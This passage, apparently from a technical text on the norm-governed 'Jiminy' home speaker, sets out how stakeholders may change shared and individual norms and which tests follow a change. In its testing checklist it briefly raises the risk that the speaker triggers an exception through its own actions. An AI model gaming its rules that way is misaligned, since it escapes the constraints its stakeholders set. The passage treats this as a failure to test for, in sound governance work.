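A stakeholder should normally be free to change its own list of norms, because the list is supposed to express its views. Changes to anything the stakeholders share need everyone's approval, or approval by a procedure they have all accepted. The shared parts include the ranking rules, the list of contraries, the definitions of terms such as "threat", and the list of stakeholders.

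Changes to a stakeholder's own list can still affect the others. For example, if the manufacturer withdrew its norm about registration in Norway, the duty to follow the GDPR would disappear from the Jiminy's recommendation without any change to the law's list. Everyone should therefore be notified of a change and the cases in which it alters the speaker's decision, and have time to object. If anyone objects, the change should go through the procedure for shared rules.

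Some changes should also take effect only after a delay. Otherwise a plotter who lives in the house could delete the norm on reporting threats just before making a call.

After any change, the designer has to repeat several tests:

- **Contradictions:** adding one rule to a set of 39 creates 39 new pairs and 741 new groups of three. Since a satisfiability checker needs less than a minute for a set of this size, it can simply check the whole set again.
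- **Old cases:** the designer should run every stored case through the old and new versions, and show stakeholders each decision that differs.
- **New cases:** a fresh set of withheld cases should concentrate on situations that the change affects. A 1% bound for those situations again requires 300 of them without a failure.
- **Exceptions:** if the change adds an exception, someone should check whether the speaker can trigger it by its own actions.

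If a language model reads all the norms together, changing one may alter how the model applies the others, so the new cases have to cover the whole base. They also have to cover the whole base when the manufacturer replaces the model, even if the norms haven't changed.
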